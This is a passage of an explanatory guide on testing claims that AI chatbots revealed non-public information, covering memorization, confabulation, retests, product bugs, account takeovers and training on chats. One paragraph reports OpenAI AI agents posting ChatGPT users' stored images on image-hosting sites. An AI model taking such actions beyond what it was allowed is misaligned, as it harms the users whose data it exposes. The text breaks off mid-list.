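# Judging claims that an AI model revealed information found in no public source

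## What such a claim says and what could explain it

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer typed questions using a language model, a statistical system that has learned from a very large body of text. People sometimes report that a chatbot gave them information it should have had no access to, such as a private phone number, a passage from an internal document or an unpublished result. Some of these reports describe real leaks, while others describe guesses, inventions, or things the user typed in months earlier and forgot. The chatbot's answer can look the same in every case.

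In March 2026, Gemini gave a stranger Daniel Abraham's phone number as the customer service line of PayBox, a payment app that has no such line. Abraham's number had appeared online once, in 2015. Later queries to Gemini returned other wrong numbers. Eileen Guo reported the case in *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (MIT Technology Review, May 2026). Her article also covered research by Yael Eiger, a doctoral student, into how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others. A 2026 news note of the same title from the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab describes that research as ongoing.

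Nobody outside Google can say why Gemini gave Abraham's number. The 2015 page may have been in its training data, the text the model learned from, and Gemini may have reproduced the number eleven years later. It may instead have searched the web while answering and taken the number from an old page. Or it may have made up a plausible number that happened to be Abraham's. The other wrong numbers fit this last explanation well, but they don't rule out the others, because a model that had stored many people's numbers could also give a different one each time. An investigator would need to know whether the 2015 page was in the training data and what text Gemini received along with the stranger's question, and outsiders can't check either.

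### Four parts of the claim

The claim that a model revealed information found in no public source is really four claims, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. The product really showed this text.
2. The detail is specific and true.
3. No public source contains it.
4. Neither the user nor the product supplied it.

Here, a public source is a document that someone outside the parties involved could have obtained at some time, even if a search engine doesn't find it today.

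The evidence that the product showed the text is usually a screenshot. Reports from several unconnected people are better evidence than one image, because anybody can edit an image or crop out the earlier part of the conversation. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no...*, reported that a Spanish engineer identified only as Fernando received at least eight calls and messages between August and October 2026 from people trying to reach businesses he had nothing to do with. They asked about a refund from an online pharmacy, a used mountain bike and an order of mangoes in Toledo, among other things. The pharmacy customer sent Fernando a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, one of Google's models, gave his number as the pharmacy's. Most of the others he could trace also led to Gemini Flash, and one led to ChatGPT.

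In both men's cases, the digits belonged to a real person, but the answer was still false. Gemini presented Abraham's number as PayBox's, so "Gemini revealed Abraham's number" is a fair description of what happened to him but a poor one of what the answer asserted. If a stranger had asked for Abraham's number by name and received it, that would have been much stronger evidence that the model had stored a link between him and the digits. The detail also has to be specific, because a vague one, such as a recent quarrel with a colleague, is true of many people.

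The claim that no public source existed fails in Abraham's case because of the 2015 page, but Fernando's case is less clear. Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* reports that an ordinary Google search for his number found nothing. However, he has had the line only since 2021 and suspects that it once belonged to a company, in which case an old business directory may have printed it.

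The remaining possibility is that the detail was already in the conversation. Many chatbots now also keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, point out that people often cannot remember everything they have entered, and so come to feel that ChatGPT knows more about them than they do. Such a user can sincerely report that the chatbot had no way of knowing the detail, even though the user had supplied it.

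### How a model produces a phone number

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a common word, part of a rarer one, or a digit or two. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to assign a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* gives the example of "Harry" followed by a blank, where the likely continuations include "Styles" and "Potter".

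The picking is called sampling, and it normally involves chance. The software draws from among the probable tokens and need not choose the most probable one every time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* explains that this is why the same question may get different answers on different occasions. A single answer therefore gives an investigator little idea of whether the model would produce the same digits nine times in ten or once in a million.

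The probabilities come from the model's weights and its context. The weights are numbers fixed by training, and they store whatever the model learned from its training data. The context is all the text the model is given when it answers, including the user's messages, hidden instructions from the company that runs the product, stored memories, files and search results. The user may have seen only a small part of it. Mireshghallah and Li cite models that accept one or two million tokens of context, enough to hold several long books.

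To get the probability of a whole phone number, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt p and a sequence of tokens s₁, s₂, … sᵣ:

P(s | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(sᵣ | p, s₁, … sᵣ₋₁)

Suppose the phone number has ten digits and each digit is one token. If the model has learned nothing about phone numbers and spreads its probability evenly over the ten possible digits at every step, a given number has one chance in ten billion. If it has learned only that mobile numbers in that country start with a certain three digits, the chance rises to about one in ten million. If training has raised the probability of each correct digit to 0.9, the whole number comes out about 35% of the time. Researchers usually add the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, which gives the logarithm of the same product.

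OpenAI writes that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on", which is right in the sense that a model contains no file of documents to open and read. But a model can still reproduce its training data without such a file. If its weights give a particular ten-digit sequence a 35% chance, it will output that sequence often.

### Five explanations

Suppose now that a chatbot has produced a striking detail. There are five candidate explanations.

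- Memorization: the model gives a training sequence a probability too high to be explained by its general ability to predict text. Example: asked for a clinic's phone number, the model outputs the digits that a hundred pages in its training data repeat.
- Recombination: the model produces a true detail by joining or reasoning from several pieces of information, none of which states it. Example: from an employee's name and the firm's habit of writing addresses as first name, dot, surname, the model builds a correct email address that no page contains.
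- Coincidence: the output matches a fact although the fact played no part in producing it. Example: the model strings together a plausible mobile number, and somebody owns it.
- Confabulation: the output is fluent and specific, has no basis in training data or context, and appears as fact. Example: the model supplies a help line for a company that runs none.
- Another route into the product: the detail was in the context. Example: a chatbot mentions the name of the user's dog, which the user typed in last spring and the product saved.

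Mireshghallah and Li also have a list of five, but theirs sorts incidents in which personal data did get out, through memorized text, breached servers, leaky contexts, inference or web search. Someone testing a report doesn't yet know whether anything got out, so the tester's list has to include coincidence and confabulation, which involve no leak.

Confabulation explains how the text arose, and coincidence explains why it matches something in the world. A made-up detail that turns out to be real needs both explanations. Google warns that Gemini can "confidently and convincingly" generate inaccurate information. Most confabulated details match nothing and go unreported. How surprising a match is depends on how many numbers are in use.

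Memorization and recombination are harder to tell apart than the definitions suggest. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested three multilingual models whose training data can be inspected, by prompting each with the 100 tokens that came just before an email address or phone number in that data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 118 phone numbers correctly, or 0.23% of those tried. In these successful cases, the prompt already overlapped with the number by 85% on average, compared with 18% in the unsuccessful ones. Often it contained a fax number that differed from the target by a digit or two. Many researchers would still have counted all 118 as memorized. When prompted with the owner's name instead, the models produced the right phone number in fewer than one attempt in ten thousand.

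These models are small compared with Gemini, and larger models tend to memorize more, so their percentages do not apply to it. But with Gemini too, a correct string of digits does not prove memorization until someone has checked what the prompt revealed. Researchers usually prove memorization with a matched comparison, running the same test on similar text the model cannot have seen.

Different parts of a single answer can also have different explanations. In Abraham's case, the claim that PayBox had such a line looks like confabulation, whether the digits came from memorized text, came from a search result or were made up. Even within one phone number, the model may have learned the prefix from thousands of examples and produced the final digits by chance. So it helps to ask separately why the model named this company and why it gave this number.

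### Weighing the explanations against each other

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change the balance between two explanations. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. The odds before considering the evidence should reflect base rates, meaning how often each explanation is true of chatbot answers in general.

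Abraham's case can be worked through with invented numbers. After seeing the first answer, an investigator thinks the model is twice as likely to have made up the digits as to have memorized them from the 2015 page, which gives odds of 2:1. The investigator then asks Gemini the same question again and gets a different number. If the model made up the digits, the probability of getting a different number is, say, 0.9. If it memorized them, the probability is only 0.3, because it would have had a fair chance of repeating the number. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the odds that the digits were made up rise from 2:1 to 6:1.

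It would be tempting to stop there and announce that the number was made up. But the calculation left out web search. If Gemini took the number from an old page the first time, it could easily have landed on another page the second time, so under that explanation too a different number has a probability of about 0.9. With all three in play:

| Explanation for the digits | Before | Probability of a different number on asking again | After |
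|---|---|---|---|
| Made up, and matched Abraham's by coincidence | 50% | 0.9 | 60% |
| Memorized from the 2015 page | 25% | 0.3 | 10% |
| Taken from a search result | 25% | 0.9 | 30% |

The last column is the product of the two before it, rescaled to add up to 100%. The second answer makes memorization much less likely but leaves the odds between invention and search at 2 to 1. Only different evidence could separate those two, such as a record of whether Gemini ran a search.

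Judging whether the model knew Abraham's number requires the ratio of two probabilities: that the model would produce the number by chance, and that it would produce the number if it had memorized it. People who consider only the first tend to calculate that a random ten-digit number had one chance in ten billion of being Abraham's, and wrongly conclude that the model must have known it. The second probability may also be tiny, because a model that had memorized the number might rarely give it in reply to a question about PayBox. Mireshghallah and Li argue in a position paper that text which appeared fewer than four times in training is not a significant source of leaks, though this is a tendency that allows exceptions. Abraham's number appeared once, as far as anyone has found.

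Fernando's case points the other way, because the assistants gave out his number repeatedly. *ChatGPT y Gemini dan por error el móvil de un particular* (Elia, 2026) reports two specialists' competing explanations. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that the assistants are picking up numbers that certain web pages associate with businesses. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the model may generate the number without any such record, since some sequences come up more often than others in models' errors. Google also attributed the answers to a possible hallucination, the industry's usual word for confabulation. The repetition would strongly support Petrini's explanation if models chose digits evenly. Because they do not, it is weaker evidence, and how much weaker depends on how uneven their choices are, which nobody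 has measured for this number. An old directory listing the number under a pharmacy or a bicycle shop would be much stronger evidence, since we would expect a record of that kind if Petrini is right but not if Hernández-Orallo is.

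## Whether the detail came from the trained model or from elsewhere in the product

In Abraham's case, the answers alone could not show which of two explanations was right, but a record of whether Gemini had run a web search would have. Most reports have a similar gap, and the striking text could have come from the weights, from something in the context, or from a software fault or an intruder that put another person's text on the user's screen. Sources outside the weights are easier to check because they tend to leave records, so an investigator should start with them.

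### Web search and the user's own hints

Many chatbots can search the web without being asked. A search usually leaves a link beside the answer or a notice that it ran. Some products also keep a log of tool calls, which are the model's requests for other software to run a search or open a file. A lack of links is only weak evidence that no search ran, since a model can use a search result without citing it.

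Eiger researches finding people through chatbots with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab. In one test, ChatGPT asked the students for details that would narrow the search for a professor, then returned the professor's address from property records. By then the students had told ChatGPT whom they were looking for and what set this person apart from others, but the address would look like a revelation to someone who saw only that last answer.

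Suppose, for illustration, that 400 homeowners in a state share the professor's name. If the user adds the town, ten may remain, and if the user adds a spouse's first name, perhaps one. The user's details have then identified the right person, and the records supply only the street and house number. This is still a privacy problem, because the chatbot makes the search much easier for a stalker, but it is not evidence that the weights held the address.

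A user's hints can make a model seem to reveal something it didn't know, even when the product has not run a search. Someone who asks whether a colleague is leaving to start a rival firm has already given the model the rumour, and a model that agrees and elaborates has revealed very little. The hint is in the user's earlier messages, so it can be found only if the whole conversation has been kept. A simple check is to cross out everything in the answer that the user had already typed or implied, and then judge what is left.

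### Memories, account data and connected files

The user may also have supplied the detail in a much earlier conversation. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (2026) that, by July 2026, ordinary chats with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could draw on both memories of the user's past conversations and web pages. Products with a memory usually list what they have saved on a settings page, where the user can look for the detail.

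That list may be incomplete. *Inside Claude Code*, an article on Anthropic's coding tool, describes saved transcript files that the tool does not load into its context but can search for relevant lines. A detail from an old session can therefore reappear even if it was not in the context when the new session began. The tool also writes a 20,000-token summary when a conversation nears its context limit. A user who searches the saved notes for an exact phrase could miss a paraphrase of it.

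Another approach is to ask the chatbot. *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (Brian X. Chen, The Star, 2026) offers prompts for finding out what Gemini and ChatGPT have inferred about their user. The answers can jog a user's memory, but the saved records are better evidence, because a model's account of where it got something may itself be made up.

Account data are harder to spot because products seldom display the hidden instructions in which they may place the user's name or approximate location. A person who never mentioned a home town may find it uncanny when the chatbot recommends a café there. To check for this, the investigator has to ask again from an account in another name or a connection in another city and see whether the detail changes too.

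Details from uploaded files and connected services, such as an email account or a company's shared drive, are easier to trace. The files usually appear in the conversation, the services appear in the account's settings, and a log of tool calls can show which document the software opened. If a chatbot quotes a company's internal document, the company should first find out whether the employee who asked had connected the drive that holds it.

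### The chat titles of March 2023

Sometimes a product really does show one user's data to another. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of strangers' conversations in their own chat history. OpenAI took the service offline and traced the fault to a bug in redis-py, an open-source library. Its servers kept copies of user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, and fetched them through a shared pool of connections. The fault worked like this:

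1. The server sent a request for one user's data through a connection.
2. Something cancelled the request before the server had collected the reply.
3. The connection went back to the pool with the reply still in it.
4. The server used the same connection for another user and collected the first user's data.

Usually the result was an error message. Occasionally the leftover data happened to be the right type for the request, and the second user saw a normal-looking page with somebody else's information. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI had made a server change that caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made such mix-ups more likely.

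Users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The bug may have exposed payment information, including names, addresses and the last four digits of credit cards, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believed that very few people's data had actually reached someone else. Some of the card digits went out in confirmation emails to the wrong subscribers. Those digits came from billing records that the server had mixed up, not from anything the model had memorized.

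When a product fault shows users other people's data, the main evidence is on the company's servers. After one such fault, OpenAI combined several sources of data to identify the affected users and improved its logging to detect any recurrence. Outsiders have to rely on timing. If many unconnected people report seeing strangers' data within the same few hours, and the reports stop after a repair, a fault is a good explanation.

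### The pharmacy passwords of January 2024

Ten months later, it seemed to have happened again. Chase Whiteside, a reader of the technology site Ars Technica, used ChatGPT to think up names for colours in a palette. When he came back moments later, his history contained conversations he had not written. He sent the site seven screenshots.

Ars Technica published a story saying that ChatGPT was leaking private conversations. One conversation contained several pairs of usernames and passwords, apparently for a support system used by employees of a pharmacy's prescription drug portal. The writer seemed to be an employee who was furious with the portal while trying to fix it. The conversation also included the software's name and the store's number, and a link to the full version revealed more passwords. Other conversations contained the name of a presentation, details of an unpublished research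 proposal and a piece of computer code.

OpenAI then gave a different explanation, which now appears above the original story in Ars Technica's *OpenAI says mysterious chat histories resulted from account takeover* (2024). Whiteside logs in from Brooklyn, but the company had found successful logins to his account from Sri Lanka, and conversations created from there in the same period. According to OpenAI, the pattern matched cases in which someone adds a stolen account to a "pool" that gives other people free access to ChatGPT. In a statement to Android Authority, which published *ChatGPT appears to have leaked private conversations* (2024), OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT had shown anyone another user's history.

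Whiteside doubted this. His password had nine characters, with upper- and lowercase letters and special characters, and he used it elsewhere only for a Microsoft account. He also said the strange conversations had appeared all at once, during a short break.

Whiteside's password is weaker evidence against a stolen login than it seems, because malware that records typing can copy a strong password as easily as a weak one. Stolen logins were also common. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's your fault your ChatGPT account got breached* reported that more than 100,000 ChatGPT accounts had turned up on the dark web, which OpenAI blamed on malware on people's own devices. The timing is better evidence, since strangers sharing an account would add conversations one by one, but his browser may not have refreshed the list until he came back.

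The chat history and the Sri Lankan logins make OpenAI's explanation, an account takeover, the likelier one. Whiteside found complete conversations on unrelated subjects, as would be expected if several people shared one account, whereas the 2023 fault had exposed titles and perhaps a first message. A takeover is not certain, because the public has only OpenAI's description of the logins, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the answer. Whiteside could not check the logins himself. Ars Technica pointed out that ChatGPT gave users no list of recent logins and no way to require a second proof of identity besides the password. OpenAI now encourages users to turn on that second check.

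Under both explanations, the passwords came from text that other people had put into ChatGPT, so the case is not evidence of what the weights contained. It is still easy to remember it as ChatGPT revealing strangers' passwords. Techzine's *ChatGPT's recent leak the result of account takeover* still opens with the original claim that ChatGPT stored other users' conversations in someone's history, and mentions the takeover in an update underneath.

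Even a list of logins would not reveal every intruder. In October 2026, OpenAI fixed a flaw that could have let an attacker read a user's private chats and act in the user's name after the user opened a link to a shared conversation. InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026) explains that the attacker's code ran inside the victim's own session, so there would have been no separate login by the attacker. Parameter, the security team that discovered the flaw, tested it only on its own accounts.

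### When the stranger may not exist

A model is unlikely to have invented the whole conversations in Whiteside's sidebar history. A single answer that seems to belong to somebody else is harder to judge. On June 5, 2026, while several Claude models were failing, developers reported that Anthropic's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the models, had returned answers to other customers' questions. One user opened Claude and found it writing an article about sport in Colombia, unrelated to the request, according to 新智元's *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026).

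VPNCentral's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* noted that Anthropic's incident report described elevated errors and did not say that anyone's data had been exposed. TechRound reported that Anthropic was investigating the claim. cside's *AI API security* (2026) argued that the reports fitted the kind of fault that OpenAI had in 2023, in which shared equipment under heavy load sends a reply to the wrong customer. They do fit, but cside sells security software, and a malfunctioning model can also produce an irrelevant article by itself. The evidence for a misdirected reply would be far better if a second customer recognised the Colombian article as the answer to their own request.

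Users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, have had the same argument with its staff. *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed* (2026), by a user called canardleteer, describes how the tool's agent was working in English on a Linux computer when it suddenly turned to a Chinese-language web project on somebody's Mac. It named a personal folder, "/Users/pcy", and specific files. Cursor's staff replied that the model had made all this up. The user thought the details were too specific for that. The model gave the same answer when asked, but its answer is not independent support.

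The user then checked the log of tool calls and found no web search. The strange folder first appeared when the model tried to read a file in it, right after some legitimate work and with no new message from the user in between. Every attempt to open the files failed because they were not on the user's computer. Web search and the user's own disk are therefore very unlikely sources. But the user could not tell from their copy of the log whether another customer's text had accidentally entered the context on a server, or whether the model had memorized the path in training or invented it. Staff filed a ticket, but no one in the thread answered the user's later requests for updates.

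In another thread, *Cross-session content leakage*, attempts to open the foreign files ended in "File not found". Cursor's staff argued that the files must therefore be invented, but the error is about equally probable if they were a real stranger's, since those would also be missing from the user's computer. The staff had a better argument in *Foreign code in agent response*, where they checked the logs and found no other account linked to the session, and the unfamiliar code was generic template material. Even so, a log of accounts might not record a mix-up like the one in 2023, which happened in the connections between servers.

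### A clean retest

The most useful thing an investigator can do from outside is to ask again with the other routes closed. A clean retest has five parts:

1. Save the full original conversation, with the date, the product, the exact model version and the settings.
2. Turn off web search and disconnect all files and services.
3. Use a fresh account with memory switched off.
4. Ask in neutral words that contain no part of the detail.
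5. Repeat the question several times, each time in a new conversation, and keep every answer, including the wrong ones.

Switching search off in the settings is not always enough, and some interfaces offer no such switch. One tester tried to find out whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B could reproduce the canary of BIG-bench, a collection of test questions for language models. The canary is a long, random-looking string that BIG-bench's makers put into their files so that developers could keep those files out of training data. On Meta's own chat site, the product searched the web and found the string there, so the result did not show whether the model could produce it from its weights. The tester then moved to a site for comparing models, hoping that it gave them no access to outside tools, and there the model produced the correct string. When the developer has published the weights, as Meta has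 with this model, an investigator can rule out web search by running the model on a computer with no internet connection.

The tester's final prompt suggested that the model might know the string and asked it to try, but it contained none of the characters, so the correct answer could not have come from the prompt. Capitalisation affected the answers of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It usually recognised the real collection of tests when the tester wrote "BIG-bench", but described one that does not exist when the tester wrote "BIG-BENCH". A retest should therefore try a few neutral phrasings, including the original if it revealed none of the answer.

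The number of repetitions needed depends on how often the model would produce the detail. If it does so with probability p in each run, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a detail with a 35% chance per run, ten misses in a row would happen only about 1% of the time, so they are strong evidence that something has changed since the original answer. For a detail with a 1% chance, ten misses would happen about 90% of the time, so they are almost no evidence of a change. It would take about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing that detail at least once.

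If the detail comes back in a clean retest, the trained model can probably produce it without the product's other features, and the investigator can then ask whether the model memorized it, worked it out or guessed it by chance. If it doesn't come back, the investigator can turn the features back on one at a time. A detail that returns reliably with the memory feature on, and never with it off, almost certainly came from that feature.

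All this assumes that the retest reaches the same model in the same product, which may no longer be possible. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in its Claude Code tool, and it reversed the change on April 7. A change on March 26 introduced a bug that repeatedly cleared the model's earlier thinking in some sessions, which made Claude seem forgetful until Anthropic fixed it on April 10. The affected models kept the names Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 throughout. A user who got a striking answer in February and retested it in late March could have recorded the right model name and still tested a product that behaved differently.

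Companies also withdraw models from products. According to Claude Marketplaces, OpenAI planned to remove GPT-5.4 from Codex, its coding tool, on August 31, 2026 for people who sign in with a ChatGPT account, but keep it available through the API. An investigator can still question such a model, but without the hidden instructions and stored memories it had in the original product. If the investigator tests a newer model instead, it may have learned the detail from news coverage of the first report.

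Retesting can't recreate a fault that lasted a few hours, so the only good evidence of one is in the company's own logs. A user who sees what looks like a stranger's data should write down the time and any request number straight away, and report them while the company still has the records.

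## What counts as a public source, and what a failed search shows

When a detail comes back in a clean retest, the next question is whether the model could have learned it from a public page. The person reporting the detail will often say this is impossible because they searched for it and found nothing. A failed search can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how they searched and what they mean by "not public".

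### Eight meanings of "not public"

People use the phrase "found in no public source" for at least eight situations. Some involve crawlers, programs that automatically visit and copy web pages and supply much of the text that models learn from. Others involve data brokers, companies that gather personal details from many records and sell them. In the table, a source counts as public if an outsider could ever have obtained it.

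| What "not public" means | Example | Public source? | Could it be in training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick search doesn't find it | A phone number that a club's page prints with dots, when the searcher typed hyphens | Yes | Yes |
| It is far down the search results | A contact list for a small workshop | Yes | Yes |
| The owner deleted it, but an archive has a copy | A former employer's staff page | Yes | Yes, from the archive or from a crawl before the deletion |
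| Readers have to pay for it | An article in a trade journal | Yes | Yes, if the developer paid for it or someone posted a copy |
| Data brokers hold it | A home address in a people-search listing | Yes | Yes, if crawlers could read the listing or the developer bought it |
| A publisher licensed it to the developer | A publisher's old files | Only if others could obtain it too | Yes |
| Someone exposed it briefly by mistake | A folder of code with the wrong privacy setting | Yes | Yes, if a crawler copied it in time |
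| It never left private hands | A draft on one person's laptop | No | Only if someone who had it gave it to the developer, perhaps by pasting it into a chatbot |

A "yes" in the last column means only that the text could be in the training data. Developers discard much of what crawlers collect, and outsiders seldom know which pages they kept.

People who say that a chatbot revealed something private usually mean something like an unpublished draft on a laptop. Often, though, they have established only that a quick search didn't find the information, and a quick search can also miss public material, such as a club's web page.

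### Two phone numbers that had a source

Guo's article also described a chatbot giving out the phone number of Yael Eiger, a doctoral student whose research the article covered. Eiger had shared the number once, for a workshop, but it ranked so low in search results that her colleague would not have found it by searching. The colleague could have searched honestly, found nothing and concluded that the number was private. Eiger could better explain the chatbot's answer because she knew about the workshop.

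Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, asked several chatbots for his own phone number. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) reports that ChatGPT replied with an old address and a number he had used for many years before he moved to Australia. Both were in a PDF of a freedom-of-information request he made to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016, and he thinks ChatGPT took them from there.

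That is a reasonable guess. One obscure document contained both details, and both were out of date, as we would expect if they came from something written before he moved. But data brokers keep old numbers and addresses too, so the match doesn't prove that ChatGPT used this PDF. It also doesn't show that the number was in the weights. Novak describes the chatbot as "doing the search", and it may well have found the document while answering. The PDF does show that a public source existed, which is enough to refute a claim that ChatGPT revealed something never published.

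When Novak asked for another number for Matt Novak in California, ChatGPT gave him one belonging to a different Matt Novak in the Los Angeles area. A stranger who checked that number and reached a Matt Novak might have counted it as a success.

The other chatbots' refusals are poor evidence of what they could have found or produced. Gemini refused when Novak asked for his number by name, but when he typed in a number that he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini correctly named him. Perplexity, an AI search product, also refused to give his phone number but gave his username on Signal, a messaging app. So if one chatbot answers and another refuses, they may have different privacy rules rather than access to different information.

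### Code that was public for a short time

Lasso, an Israeli security company, found a third source while investigating a much more serious accusation. In August 2024, a LinkedIn post claimed that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories and exposing their contents. GitHub is a site where programmers store code, and a repository is a project folder that its owner can make public or private.

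Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) explains that the repository in the post had once been public. GitHub returned a "page not found" error for it, but Microsoft's Bing still listed its pages. Each time Lasso asked ChatGPT about the repository, ChatGPT said that it had no direct access to the data and made up hypothetical contents to suit the repository's name. These repeated tests gave no sign that ChatGPT had the repository's code. Even if ChatGPT did have the code, a crawler could have copied it while the repository was still public.

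Lasso then found that Bing also listed one of Lasso's own private repositories, which someone had briefly made public by mistake. ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that the repository existed but produced nothing from it. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, returned real data from the period when the repository was public, probably because it could read copies of the pages that Bing had saved in its cache.

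To find out how common this was, Lasso went through four steps:

1. It took a public log of GitHub activity and listed the repositories belonging to organisations that had been public at some point in 2024.
2. It tried to open each one on GitHub. An error meant that the owner had since deleted the repository or made it private.
3. It searched Bing for saved copies of the missing repositories.
4. It scanned those copies for access keys and other secrets.

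Lasso recovered data from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, and found more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets. TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025) describes the data as accessible through Copilot. This claim goes somewhat beyond what the four steps show, because they measure what Bing had saved, and Lasso describes trying Copilot itself on only a few repositories. Lasso had named Amazon Web Services as affected, but Amazon Web Services denied this. Lasso removed the company's name on legal advice but stood by its research.

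Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024. Microsoft rated it as low severity and, from December, stopped showing links to the saved copies in Bing's results, but Copilot could still use them. In January 2025, Lasso read about a tool whose repository was no longer on GitHub, asked Copilot for the code and got it. Someone checking that answer would have found an error page on GitHub and no saved copy through Bing, and could easily have concluded that Copilot had revealed private code.

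Lasso warns that anything public even for a moment may end up in training data. That is possible, but its experiments show only that a chatbot can read saved pages when it answers. This puts the text in the model's context and doesn't show that the model was trained on it.

The GitHub log can also help test claims that a model reproduced code from a private repository. It can show whether the repository was ever public, even if no copy of the code remains.

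### Chats as training data

A document can also enter the training data without having been public, because developers train models on what people type into chatbots. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) reports on a study of 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies used chats for training by default. Jennifer King, who led the study, warned that they may also train on files that users upload. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, September 2026) lists Grok, xAI's chatbot, among those that collect conversations to improve their responses.

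The details differ by company. The table below draws on OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (as of August 2026), Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) with its accompanying answers of August 10, and Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (August 28, 2025).

| Company | What it may train on | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex content, unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, the whole conversation. | Temporary chats. Business and API data, unless the customer opts in. |
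| Google | Gemini chats and shared files while the "Keep Activity" setting is on. If it is off and the user sends feedback, up to the last 24 hours of chats. | Temporary chats. Other chats while the setting is off. |
| Anthropic | Chats and coding sessions on the Free, Pro and Max plans, if the user allows it. | Conversations the user has deleted, from future training. Commercial and API data. |

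Anthropic describes training on users' conversations as a choice they make when they sign up or in a pop-up window, while Stanford HAI describes it as the default unless the user opts out. According to ConductAtlas, which summarises companies' legal terms, Anthropic's privacy policy of January 12, 2026 allows training on conversations flagged for safety review or sent in as feedback, even if the user has opted out.

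The settings that matter are those in force when the conversation took place. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, so someone who opted out this morning may already have contributed last year's chats to training. Anthropic's 2025 change applied to new chats and to old ones that users resumed. An investigator should find out when the text was typed, on what kind of account, and with which settings.

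A document's author seldom knows what everyone who received it did with it. Suppose 20 people received an unpublished report, and each had a 5% chance of pasting it into a chatbot with training switched on. If they acted independently, the chance that at least one of them did so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The author could still truthfully say that the report was never published and that they never showed it to a chatbot. The employer's business contract may rule out training, but it doesn't cover an employee's personal account.

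Companies try to remove personal details from the user data they hold for training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, reports that OpenAI deletes account details and then runs a filter that strips out names, contact details and account numbers. The article is about images that users had put into ChatGPT. OpenAI held them for training, and its AI agents then posted them on image-hosting sites. According to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some personal information may survive the process. Even a perfect filter would do more to protect a phone number than an unpublished chemical formula, because the formula contains no names or contact details to remove.

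For a model to repeat a chat, the company needs more than permission to train on it. The company must also select the chat and train the model on it, and the resulting weights must give the text a high probability. This seldom happens with text that occurs only once. If the chat took place after the company had finished training the model, the weights can't contain it.

### What a failed search is worth

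Let s be the probability that a search would find a source if one existed. If a source does exist, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − s. If none exists, it is certain to find nothing, leaving aside false matches. The likelihood ratio in favour of "no source exists" is therefore:

1 / (1 − s)

With s = 0.5, finding nothing is twice as likely when no source exists as when one does. With s = 0.95, it is 20 times as likely. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a certain detail has no public source, which is odds of 1 to 4:

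| Probability that the search finds an existing source (s) | Likelihood ratio | Chance that no source exists, after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.05 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 83% |

A search for a number as hard to find as Eiger's might belong in the top row. If so, a failed search would raise the investigator's estimate only from 20% to 21%, which is hardly worth mentioning.

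People rarely know s, the chance that a search would find the information if it had once been public, but they can estimate it by searching for things they know were once public. Someone investigating a phone number could collect 20 others that appeared on small web pages of about the same age and count how many the same search finds. If it finds ten, s is about 0.5. This estimate will tend to be too high, because pages that are easy to collect for the test are also easy to search for.

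Repeating a search helps only if the new search can find sources the old one missed. If a quick search finds half of all existing sources, later searches must together find nine-tenths of the rest to raise s to 0.95. Typing the same words into a second search engine that covers the same pages will add almost nothing.

Even an excellent search can't distinguish a leaked private document from an invented one. If a chatbot produces what looks like a company's internal memo, a thorough search should find no trace of it whether the memo is real but has never been public or the chatbot made it up. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is 1, so if invention was ten times as likely as a leak before the search, it is still ten times as likely afterwards. To tell which is true, somebody has to check the memo against the company's own files.

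### Searches that find more

Several kinds of search can reach sources that a quick one misses:

- Exact phrases. Put a distinctive string of words in quotation marks, and try a phone number with spaces, dots, hyphens and the country code. Search for the detail on its own as well as with the person's name, since the page may not include the name.
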